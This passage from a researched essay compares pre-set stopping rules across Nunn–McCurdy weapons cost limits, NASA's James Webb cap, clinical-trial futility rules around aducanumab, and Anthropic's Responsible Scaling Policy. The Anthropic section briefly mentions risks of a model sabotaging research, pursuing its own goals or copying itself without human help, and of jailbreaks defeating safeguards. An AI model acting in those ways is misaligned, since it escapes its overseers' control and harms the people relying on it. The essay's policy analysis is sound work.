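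The Pentagon continued the program because it considered the missile indispensable, and a cost limit does little to restrain a sponsor who believes that. Sunk cost probably had little to do with the decision. The missile had not flown and was years from production, so most of the money was still to be spent.

The review did change the project. The Air Force had planned to convert the Minuteman silos and reuse most of the old cable routes. According to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*, the Air Force said in an October 2026 notice that cost, schedule and engineering problems made this plan unworkable and that it would build new silos instead. It expects to finish the new plan's environmental review in spring 2028. The Army Corps of Engineers has reportedly taken over some of the ground construction from Northrop Grumman, the main contractor.

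Technical work on the missile and its launch systems continued throughout the restructuring, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026), and the Pentagon requested another $4.6 billion for Sentinel for 2027. The Air Force expected a new development approval by the end of 2026. It expected the first operational missiles in the early 2030s instead of 2029. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) put the first flight at March 2028, about four years late, although the Air Force was planning a test launch from a pad in 2027.

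In April 2026, the general in charge told Congress that a new cost estimate would be ready in the summer, but Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported in September that it was not. The $141 billion estimate used for the certification predates the decision to build new silos. The Pentagon withdrew the programme's baselines along with its development approval. Until it sets new baselines, there appears to be no approved figure against which to declare another breach.

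### NASA's 30 percent rule and the James Webb telescope

NASA's rule comes from the NASA Authorization Act of 2005 and applies to the development cost of a whole project, so changing the number of units can't hide an overrun. If the cost rises more than 15 percent above the baseline, or the schedule slips by six months, NASA must report to Congress. If the cost rises more than 30 percent, Congress has 18 months from that report to pass a law authorising the project to continue. Otherwise, NASA may spend money only on closing the project down.

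This threshold is stronger than the Pentagon's because the agency running the project can't lift it. But the Act counts any later appropriation for the named project as an authorisation, so Congress can save a project with one line in the annual budget, without holding a separate vote on whether to continue.

Congress kept funding the James Webb Space Telescope after it breached the 30 percent limit on cost growth. In 2009 NASA set a baseline cost of about $5 billion and a launch date of 2014. An independent panel reported in 2010 that the telescope was technically sound but that NASA had never budgeted enough for it. NASA's 2011 plan put the cost at $8.8 billion and the launch in October 2018. A House subcommittee proposed cancelling the telescope in July 2011, when NASA had spent more than $3 billion on it. In November Congress funded it but capped the cost of design and development at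 $8 billion. Any overrun above the cap would count as a new breach of the 30 percent limit.

That breach came in 2018, after problems in assembling and testing the spacecraft. NASA now expected a total cost of $9.7 billion, including operations, and a launch in March 2021. In early 2019, Congress raised the cap to $8.8 billion. The telescope was nearly complete by then, so the forward-looking rule favoured finishing it. It launched in December 2021 and has worked very well, though Congress could not have known that at the time.

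The opening section's five questions give similar answers for both projects, except on who could lift the limit.

| | Sentinel, 2024 | James Webb, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| What was the trigger? | Unit cost 25% above the current baseline | Development cost 30% above the baseline |
| Who declared it met? | The Air Force, which runs the programme | NASA, which runs the project |
| Who could lift it? | The Secretary of Defense | Congress |
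| How much had the sponsor spent? | Just over three years of full development; most of the cost lay ahead | More than $3 billion of an expected $8.8 billion |
| What happened? | Certified and restructured; baselines withdrawn | Funded with a new baseline and a cap, which Congress later raised |

The decision moved to Congress, which was not impartial either. Barbara Mikulski, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funds NASA, represented Maryland, where NASA managed the telescope. Congress had also funded the project from the start, unlike the newcomers who did well in the experiments with executives.

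### Whether the laws make estimates more honest

Defenders of these laws can argue that their main purpose was never to cancel programmes. GAO describes Nunn–McCurdy as a way to show Congress where costs are growing and to encourage the Pentagon to control them. On this view, the threat of termination works if it leads to an honest review, even if every programme survives.

The reviews sometimes correct the official explanation for a breach. The Pentagon attributed a breach by its DDG-1000 destroyer to a cut in the order from ten ships to three, rather than to poor performance. The review required by the 2009 law also found technical problems in the programme, which had started with ten new technologies, four of them immature. The Army blamed a breach by its Apache helicopter on adding 56 newly built aircraft to a programme for upgrading old ones, but the review cited estimates that the programme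 would have had a critical breach without them. Sentinel's redesign also supports this defence, as does James Webb, whose 2011 estimate held for about six years after its first one had failed almost immediately.

There is much less evidence that the laws make the first estimates honest. In 2008, 26 years after Nunn–McCurdy was passed, GAO reported that programmes often underestimated their development costs at the start, in some cases by 30 to 40 percent. This is what one would expect if promoters believe that the Pentagon will certify their programme whatever it costs, like the entrepreneur who borrows because she expects the bank to lend again. A breach still brings an investigation, and after its breach Sentinel spent more than two years without development approval. But a manager who needs a low estimate to get a programme started may accept that risk, particularly if someone else will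 be in charge when the breach happens.

Cost breaches also tend to be reported late. Nearly 40 percent of those in GAO's data came after the decision to begin production, when there are fewer ways to change a programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) adds that Congress has little opportunity to act by the time it hears of a breach. The Pentagon's Joint Staff has tried to get earlier warning by reviewing some programmes once their cost is 10 percent above the current baseline or 25 percent above the original.

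Changes of government also seem to increase the number of breaches reported. Programmes reported 11 in 2001 and 8 in 2009, both first years of a new administration, compared with an average of fewer than six a year. This was partly because the Pentagon had skipped its full annual reports during the handovers. But in 2001 the incoming officials also chose to budget several programmes at higher, independent estimates, which pushed those programmes over the limit. The officials had no part in the original estimates and could blame their predecessors, so admitting the overruns did them little harm.

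The best available comparison of breaches before and after the 2009 reform is encouraging but weak. The Congressional Research Service reports an average of 5.7 breaches a year from 1997 to 2009 and 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012. Critical breaches fell from 3 a year to 1.2. The earlier average for all breaches includes a surge in 2005 and 2006, when Congress had just changed the baseline rule. Without those two years, it drops to about 4.3, still well above the later average.

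However, the number of breaches can fall even if cost growth doesn't. The comparison doesn't adjust for how many programmes were running or how far along they were. The Pentagon also runs some newer programmes under a faster procedure that may exempt them from Nunn–McCurdy reporting, so some overruns may no longer be counted. A fair test would compare final costs with first estimates for similar programmes from before and after 2009, including those the law doesn't cover.

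## Clinical trials: stopping rules applied by an independent committee

In many large clinical trials, a committee of outside experts examines the results while the trial is running and advises the sponsor whether to stop. The sponsor doesn't see those results. Under the US cost limits for weapons programmes, by contrast, the military service that runs a programme also declares whether it has breached the limits.

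The best-known dispute over such a decision concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. In March 2019 Biogen ended two trials of the drug on a committee's advice because they seemed likely to fail. In June 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aducanumab using data from the same two trials.

### What the sponsor settles in advance

A trial's protocol specifies the main outcome, the number of patients and the statistical test used to judge success. It also specifies the timing of any interim analysis, which is a look at the results before the trial ends, and the results that would justify stopping. The sponsor enters the trial in a public registry so that outsiders can compare the plan with what happened.

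The interim results go to a data monitoring committee. Course notes from the University of Washington (2023) describe it as three to nine outside doctors, statisticians and ethicists who usually meet once or twice a year. The FDA's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* explains that outsiders are used because people closely involved in a trial may not judge its interim data objectively. This fits the experiments in which new decision-makers dropped failing products more readily.

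The secrecy protects the trial as well as the decision. If doctors learned that a new drug was falling behind, some would withdraw their patients or enrol different ones, and the final comparison would no longer be fair. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020) also warns sponsors against questioning the committee to find out how the trial is going. A sponsor may still change the design, but any change that affects what the trial can prove needs approval from the regulator and an ethics committee.

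### Why the number of looks has to be fixed

Suppose a drug does nothing. Researchers who test it once at the 5 percent level have a 5 percent chance of finding a difference by luck. If they test five times as the data come in, and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14 percent. (It would be 23 percent if the five tests were independent, but each one reuses the patients from the tests before it.)

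When researchers analyse a trial's results repeatedly, they need a stricter test each time. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, advised that researchers who plan up to ten analyses should stop only for a difference significant at the 1 percent level. The required level depends on the number of analyses, so a sponsor who could add more later could keep testing until a result was significant by chance. Pocock found that most cancer trials at the time had no predetermined stopping rule.

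*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* points out that looking only for signs of failure doesn't raise the false-positive rate, because it gives the drug no extra chance to succeed by luck. The risk is that the researchers will give up on a drug that works.

### Futility and conditional power

A trial is futile if it has little or no chance of showing the benefit it was designed to find. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a statistically significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the patients still to come. *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility* (Ellenberg and Shaw) says that a committee may consider stopping when conditional power falls below a limit set in advance, commonly 10 to 20 percent.

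Let *t* be the share of the planned data already collected. Let *Z* be the difference between the treatment groups so far, divided by its standard error. The trial succeeds if *Z* exceeds 1.96 at the end. The part of that final score already in hand is *B* = *Z*√*t*. The remaining patients will add *θ*(1 − *t*) on average, where *θ* is the final score one would expect if the assumed effect held throughout the trial. Their contribution also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *t*). Conditional power is therefore

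1 − Φ((1.96 − *B* − *θ*(1 − *t*))/√(1 − *t*))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

If a trial has a weak result of *Z* = 0.5 at its halfway point, *B* is 0.35. If the second half goes like the first, it will add another 0.35, leaving the trial 1.25 short of 1.96. The probability that chance would make up the difference is about 4 percent. But the researchers presumably expected a larger effect when they designed the trial. If they planned for an 80 percent chance of success, *θ* was 2.8, and the second half would add 1.4 on average, leaving the trial only 0.21 short.

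| Assumption about the remaining patients | *θ* | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|
| The drug has no effect | 0 | 1% |
| The observed trend continues | 0.71 | 4% |
| The effect assumed in the design holds | 2.8 | 38% |

With a limit of 20 percent and the same data, the trial stops under the second assumption and continues under the third. A sponsor who sets the limit in advance but not the assumption therefore leaves the decision largely open.

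The assumed treatment effect makes a large difference to conditional power in real trials. Walter, Han and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, examined 52 trials that had stopped for futility and could calculate conditional power themselves for 25. Assuming the observed trend continued, conditional power was below 15 percent in 23 of the 25. Assuming the effect each trial was designed to detect, it was below 15 percent in only 8 and above 50 percent in 6.

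Neither assumption is clearly right, because the design effect is optimistic once early results have been poor, but early results are imprecise. *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) gives the example of a trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of 10 units. If the estimate at the halfway point is 5, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −3.5 to 13.5, so the drug might be useless or might have an effect larger than 10 units.

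The timing of the interim analysis also has to be set in advance. In a hypothetical trial that Ellenberg and Shaw describe, the new drug is doing slightly worse than the old one. Assuming the effect the trial was designed to detect, conditional power is 63 percent if the committee reviews the data a quarter of the way through, 17 percent halfway through and under 1 percent two-thirds of the way through.

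### Whether the sponsor would want to stop anyway

Unlike the cost limits in the previous section, a futility limit depends only on the trial's chance of success from now on, not on what the sponsor has spent, as the forward-looking rule recommends. Sponsors may therefore find futility limits easier to keep than limits on total cost, since stopping a hopeless trial saves them money.

The sponsor's interest can still conflict with the limit. Suppose finishing the trial costs another 50 and a successful drug would be worth 1,000. The sponsor gains by continuing whenever the chance of success is above 5 percent, so a 20 percent limit would stop some trials that the sponsor would rather finish. The main reason for stopping those trials is to protect the patients, who bear side effects and inconvenience that the sponsor's calculation mostly leaves out. Keeping the sponsor blind to the results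 also makes that calculation hard to do.

### Binding and non-binding limits

A futility limit is binding if the statistical plan assumes that the sponsor will always obey it. For example, a trial might have one interim analysis, at the halfway point, and stop if conditional power under the observed trend is below 20 percent. A useless drug normally has a 2.5 percent chance of passing the final test. Always stopping at the limit lowers that chance to about 2 percent, because some of the useless drugs that would have passed do badly in the first half. The statistician can therefore make the final test slightly easier to pass. The sponsor must then obey the limit, because continuing past it would raise the false-positive rate above what the plan allows, as *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement* explains.

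With a non-binding limit, the statistician leaves the final test unchanged, so the committee or the sponsor can continue past the limit without raising the risk of a false positive above the planned level. A malaria trial in Kenya planned one interim analysis after 528 infections, with a futility limit that the researchers could set aside for other reasons (*Evaluation of the protective efficacy of a spatial repellent*). Statisticians often recommend non-binding limits, and *Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder* describes them as consistent with regulatory guidance.

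Regulators accept a stopping rule that nobody has to follow. A sponsor who carries on gains little unless the drug works, because the final test stays as hard as before. The Pentagon, by contrast, could reset a weapon's baseline after a breach, which made the next limit easier to stay under.

The committee can also let a trial continue past the limit or recommend stopping before the results reach it. In a trial of vesnarinone for severe heart failure, more patients were dying on the drug than off it, and the results crossed a futility limit. The committee let the trial continue because an earlier trial had found a benefit and patients on the drug reported a better quality of life. The trial eventually showed that vesnarinone increased mortality. This was more useful than a finding of no benefit, but continuing presumably harmed some patients. In a trial of methotrexate for heart disease,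 the committee recommended stopping when conditional power under the design effect was still 28 percent. Similar drugs had shown much smaller effects elsewhere, and methotrexate wasn't reducing inflammation.

### How Biogen came to stop the aducanumab trials

In 2015, Biogen began two essentially identical trials, ENGAGE and EMERGE, which enrolled 3,285 patients between them. Each compared a low and a high dose of aducanumab with a placebo. The main outcome was the change after 78 weeks on a dementia scale that runs from 0 to 18, with higher scores for worse symptoms.

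The plan called for one futility analysis when about half the patients had reached week 78. The committee would calculate conditional power for each trial separately, but assume that the remaining patients in both would show the average effect from the two trials combined. A trial could count as futile if its conditional power was below 20 percent. Pooling was sensible if the trials were measuring the same effect, because twice as many patients give a more precise estimate.

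At the interim analysis, patients on the high dose were doing better than those on placebo in EMERGE and worse in ENGAGE.

| | ENGAGE | EMERGE |
|---|---|---|
| High dose against placebo, data to December 2018 | 15% worse | 18% better |
| Conditional power, pooled effect as planned | 0% | 12% |
| Conditional power, each trial's own effect | 0% | 59% |
| High dose against placebo, data to March 2019 | 2% worse | 22% better |

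Both trials were below the limit that Biogen had set in advance, under the planned calculation. The independent committee recommended stopping, and Biogen (2019) announced on 21 March that it would end the trials. Up to this point, the stopping rule had held, even though it meant giving up two large trials of a drug that might have been enormously valuable.

The numbers in the third row came later, at the FDA's request. Gallo and Roychoudhury note that a trial with conditional power above 50 percent under its own trend will almost always succeed if that trend continues. By that measure, EMERGE was on course to succeed when Biogen stopped it for futility.

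They also calculated the planned rule's risks. If both trials have the effect their designers hoped for, each has a 4.6 percent chance of falling below the limit by bad luck. If the drug works in only one trial, that trial's chance of falling below the limit rises to 17 percent. Gallo and Roychoudhury conclude that a limit should serve as a warning, and that the committee should feel free to continue if the assumptions behind the limit look wrong.

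This view has considerable merit, since the limit was non-binding and the disagreement between the trials was visible at the time. But it makes the committee's judgement matter more than the numerical limit. Biogen could have reduced this problem by stating in advance what the committee should do if the two trials diverged, such as using each trial's own effect or waiting for more data. Gallo and Roychoudhury don't say that the committee was wrong, because they didn't have all the information it had.

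A sound limit can fail because of the data the committee receives. The sponsor of LUME-Lung 2, a lung cancer trial, stopped it when conditional power was about 10 percent, yet the final results showed a significant benefit. The interim analysis used local doctors' judgements of whether each patient's cancer had progressed. The final analysis included more follow-up and used a central panel's judgements, which often differed from the local doctors'.

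### The case for reviving aducanumab and the case against

By the time Biogen announced the halt, more patients had reached the end of the study period. The futility analysis had covered 1,748 patients and the new dataset covered 2,066, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Biogen announces regulatory filing plan for Aducanumab* (2019). In June 2019 the FDA told Biogen that it would have been better not to declare the trials futile. On 22 October Biogen announced that it would apply for approval.

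Biogen attributed the improvement mainly to dosage. Patients with a gene variant called APOE4 have a higher risk of brain swelling from the drug, so at first they received a lower dose. Biogen later changed the protocol to give them the full dose, a change that affected more patients in EMERGE than in ENGAGE. Later patients therefore received more of the drug, and a calculation that assumed a constant effect would have underestimated the trials' final results. Biogen also blamed the timing and criteria of the futility analysis, according to HollandBIO's *Biogen plans regulatory filing for aducanumab in Alzheimer's disease*.

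Biogen could also say that it had not invented a new test to rescue the drug. Dunn (2021), director of the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, noted in the approval memo that the data from both trials had been analyzed as specified in advance.

That answers the charge that Biogen chose a convenient method, but not that it chose a convenient trial. NeurologyLive reported that G. Caleb Alexander and colleagues saw no reason to prefer the trial in which one dose succeeded to the trial in which both doses failed. They thought the futility finding had been correct and that later analyses should not overturn it. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* describes one convention under which a trial that its sponsor has declared futile counts as negative and undergoes no further formal testing.

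The benefit in EMERGE was also small, at 0.39 points on the 18-point scale. Patients on placebo got worse by 1.74 points and patients on the high dose by 1.35, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*.

The main disagreement is whether dosage explains why the trials differed. This is plausible, but Biogen offered the explanation after seeing the results, and chance could have produced the same pattern. A new trial with everyone on the full dose could have settled the matter, and the original trials might well have done so if Biogen had let them finish. Stopping early made the evidence harder for both sides to interpret.

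We can infer little about how strong the evidence was from Biogen's decision to apply. The company had already paid for the trials, so even a modest chance of approval made applying worthwhile, and any refusal had to come from someone outside the company.

When the FDA's outside advisers met in November 2020, none of them voted in favour of aducanumab, according to a timeline from the University of Washington (2022). They considered the evidence premature and wanted a confirmatory trial (Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*). The FDA's own statisticians also dissented, as Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'* reported. The agency nevertheless granted accelerated approval in June 2021, which allows a company to sell a drug while it gathers further evidence of benefit.

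The consumer group Public Citizen thought the FDA had become too involved to judge the drug fairly. In its *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen’s BLA for Aducanumab* (2020), it objected to the agency's close collaboration with Biogen and to a briefing document the two had written together. The FDA had helped decide in 2019 that the data were usable, so it was not considering the question for the first time in 2021.

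Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it produced a result. The company said it was changing its priorities and that the decision was unrelated to safety or efficacy. If so, the 2019 futility limit did not cause the drug's withdrawal.

### How often sponsors follow the advice

A committee's recommendation does not bind the sponsor. The European Medicines Agency states that the sponsor has final responsibility and can stop the trial, but the committee cannot. Sponsors who reject the committee's advice should record their reasons. If the committee recommended stopping, the agency strongly advises them to also tell the regulator and the ethics committee.

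Sponsors seem to rarely reject the committee's recommendations. The University of Washington's course notes say that the sponsor "almost always accepts recommendations". But this is a teacher's summary, and there seems to be no published count of how often sponsors overrule a committee or continue a trial past a futility limit.

Existing surveys are only partly helpful. In 30 of the 52 futile trials that Walter and colleagues studied, the investigators stopped on the committee's advice, and in another 15 it was unclear from the published report who had decided. Because the study included only trials that had stopped, it doesn't measure how many sponsors received the same advice and continued.

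Stevely, Dimairo and colleagues (2015), in *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, looked at 68 trials with planned interim analyses, whether or not they had stopped early. Thirty had stopped for futility or safety, a far higher rate than the Pentagon's under Nunn–McCurdy. The sample probably overstates how often trials stop, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "early stopping". Only 3 of the 68 reports disclosed an unplanned departure from the design. The researchers couldn't check 41 of the reports for such departures because they had no access to the protocols.

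Many trials lack the arrangements described above. Of Walter and colleagues' 52 trials, 58 percent had no futility criterion set in advance. They also cite a survey of 894 trial protocols. Of those trials, 46 were stopped early for benefit or futility, and in 37 of the 46 the decision did not come from a formal interim analysis or stopping rule.

Other trials run to the end when a futility limit would have stopped them. *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials* (Sully, Julious and Nicholl, 2014), cited by Walter and colleagues, simulated futility analyses for publicly funded trials in Britain. It found that a single analysis could have correctly stopped 10 of 33 trials that ended with a negative result.

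### What depends on a regulator who can refuse the product

A sponsor could appoint outside experts and calculate conditional power without any regulator, and saving money on hopeless trials is reason enough to set a futility limit. But the parts of the system that restrain a sponsor who wants to continue depend much more on someone who can say no.

A drug company can't lower the standard for the final test halfway through a trial and then declare success, because the regulator will compare the result with the protocol and may reject the application. The company also has little to gain from looking at the interim results, since doing so could discredit the data it needs for approval.

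If the independent committee recommends stopping a trial and the trial's leaders disagree, the European Medicines Agency suggests a closed meeting with senior managers who have had no part in the trial. If that fails, the committee may feel it has to ask the regulator or the ethics committee to stop the trial. Sponsors know this in advance, which probably explains some of their apparent willingness to follow the committee's advice.

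Ethics committees provide some of this pressure even when no company is seeking approval. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC* describes a trial of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread. The trial had a rule to stop after the first interim analysis if fewer than half the patients in the experimental group completed the operation. The researchers had the final say, but they had to tell the ethics committee if they didn't follow the monitoring committee's advice.

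The regulator can also weaken a threshold. Fixing the pooled assumption in advance kept Biogen from choosing a more favorable one when the results came in, but the FDA was still free to ask for the 59 percent figure afterwards and give it weight.

A company that could sell its product without permission could still appoint a committee and publish a stopping rule. But if the results were bad, it could change the test or release the product anyway, and the committee's members would have nobody to appeal to. They could resign and explain why, if their contracts allowed it.

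## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, committed in September 2023 to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' dangerous abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to do so even if competitors kept going. In the United States, an AI model, unlike a new drug, can go on sale without a regulator's approval. Yet in November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, the company announced that it was postponing the training of its next model so that it could improve safety.

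### The commitment of 2023

The commitment was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that the company has since revised eight times. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model, and attaches an if-then commitment to each. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger protection against the model's misuse and theft.

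In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, expecting to know more by the time it needed them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the 2023 version as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The commitment therefore required a pause only if a model reached a threshold and Anthropic lacked the matching safeguards. The company could avoid pausing by finishing the safeguards in time, and it hoped the prospect of a delay would push its staff to do so.

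The original trigger was fairly specific. A model would automatically need stronger safeguards if it reached a set level of autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Anthropic named the tests in advance and had to repeat them at least every three months.

The tests also had to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Without a buffer, a model could pass one test and cross the danger threshold before the next. If a company tests its model each time effective compute has grown fourfold, a model that passes with at least a sixfold buffer will still be below the threshold at the next test.

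### October 2024: an argument instead of fixed tests

Version 2.0 removed most of these specifics. It made autonomous replication a checkpoint, at which Anthropic would test the model further and prepare safeguards faster but would not automatically have to apply them. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company made this change because it no longer thought the abilities it had first described were dangerous enough to need ASL-3.

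Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests might miss new dangers or give warnings too early, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It replaced the sixfold buffer with an informal estimate of how further scaling would affect the model, and extended the longest interval between tests from three months to six.

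Some of these changes followed lapses. Anthropic (2026) admitted that its latest tests had been three days late, that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the buffer. It judged the added risk to be minimal. It began tracking the missing techniques, but dealt with the late tests and the missing buffer by relaxing the rules. This looks a little like the Pentagon's rebaselining, although the lapses were small and Anthropic reported them itself.

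An affirmative case can be stricter than a test, because a company that cannot show its model is safe has to treat it as dangerous. But Anthropic itself judged whether its case was good enough. It did not say in the change log how close its models were to the old autonomy threshold. On weapons, it was still building the ASL-3 safeguards, which it would need seven months later.

### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

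Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also split the AI research threshold introduced in version 2.0 into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

In the same version, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not naturally group into levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic had not finished defining ASL-4, which the old commitment would probably have required within weeks, because the company was about to release its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

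That model was Claude Opus 4. On 14 May 2025, eight days before its release, Anthropic issued version 2.2, which narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The company had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. An amended footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider whom a state had compromised.

Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. That was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so they added little to this risk. In automated research, the main danger was sabotage by the model itself, which does not require theft.

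The reasoning is plausible, but it did not depend on anything that happened that May. Anthropic called the revision minor and did not report whether it would have met the earlier security standard. If it would have failed, the amendment allowed it to release Opus 4 on time. If it would have passed, the only obvious reason to amend the standard that week was to make the text accurate.

### The safeguards that Anthropic did apply

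Anthropic kept the central if-then commitment in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

The company applied the safeguards as a precaution, without knowing for certain that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. It can therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Requiring an affirmative case that the risk was low helped here, because with a fixed test the company could have disputed whether an unclear result met the trigger.

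Still, the threshold required Anthropic to do extra work, not to give up a product. The company found it could meet the standard at a reasonable cost, and it began selling Opus 4. The case therefore doesn't show what Anthropic would have done with a finished model and no adequate safeguards.

### Why Anthropic dropped the unilateral pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

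In version 3.0, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers show that neither state-backed thieves nor malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Those insiders include the ones Anthropic had excluded from ASL-3's scope in 2025. Its own plans are more limited and include ambitious security research, central records of its AI development and regular risk reports. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

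Anthropic gave three reasons for the change, one of which was that its measurements were ambiguous. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but unclear results persuaded nobody. It had supported a long laboratory trial of biological risk to get better evidence, but by the time such studies end, more powerful models exist. Ambiguity explains why the thresholds failed to convince outsiders. It is a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because Anthropic had already acted on an ambiguous result with Opus 4.

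Anthropic also argued that one company might be unable to meet some of the requirements for later models. It cited RAND, a research institute, which had judged in a report that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by the time such models arrived. But the original policy required Anthropic to stop if it could not build the required safeguards. Being unable to build them is therefore a reason to change the policy only if stopping would itself do harm.

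The remaining reason, competition, is therefore the crucial one. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and a company that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

In the opening section's example, a sponsor near the end of a project could gain 11.5 by finishing, but should stop because the expected harm to others was 15. Suppose rivals would cause 13 of that harm whatever the sponsor did. Finishing would then add only 2, so the sponsor should finish. But each rival can make the same calculation about the others, so all of them finish and the full harm occurs.

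The argument also assumes that one company's commitment has little effect on the others. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, which gives some reason to doubt this. If rivals copied the commitment, they may also copy its removal. As Kydland and Prescott argued about policy, choosing what looks best once others have acted can mean overlooking how that choice affects what they do next.

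Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful rivals continued. It also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, for which it deserves some credit. Anthropic admitted that it was giving up a commitment because it might not be able to keep it, whereas the Department of Energy had replaced Yucca Mountain's groundwater condition without ruling on whether the site met it, and presented the change largely as a matter of consistency.

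### The commitments that depend on competitors

The remaining parts of the pause commitment are in Appendix A of the policy. Most of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the current threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
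| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

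Anthropic's commitment to delay depends on its being ahead, and delaying uses up that lead. If the company is four months ahead and its rivals keep working, the commitment lapses after roughly four months, whether or not the safeguards are ready. The commitment to match careful competitors no longer holds if even one of them is careless. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical post on a personal blog, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Appendix A requires no delay when a careless competitor is close behind. The company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

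Anthropic also decides which situation it is in, and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve the company's risk reports. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust is an oversight body that can appoint four of the company's seven directors.

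This gives people outside management a say in the decisions where managers are most tempted to excuse a risk. However, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could use this power against the trust in a dispute over delaying a model. Each founder owns shares worth more than $20 billion.

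The board can also amend the policy after consulting the trust and publish the new version the day it takes effect. Kydland and Prescott wanted a two-year delay before changes to important rules took effect. Even a three-month delay would have kept version 2.2 from applying to the release of Opus 4.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He gives the company credit for announcing this before it had to choose, but thinks it has made agreements between AI companies, and between them and governments, harder to reach. In a follow-up post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time and most of it depends on what counts as a strong argument.

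In City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the change on the grounds that the company had said from the beginning that it would have to "rapidly iterate and improve the policy". This is a good defence of new tests and intervals, but a less persuasive one of changing the pause commitment, which Anthropic had reaffirmed. In October 2024 it described its changes as adding flexibility while keeping the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by recalling that commitment.

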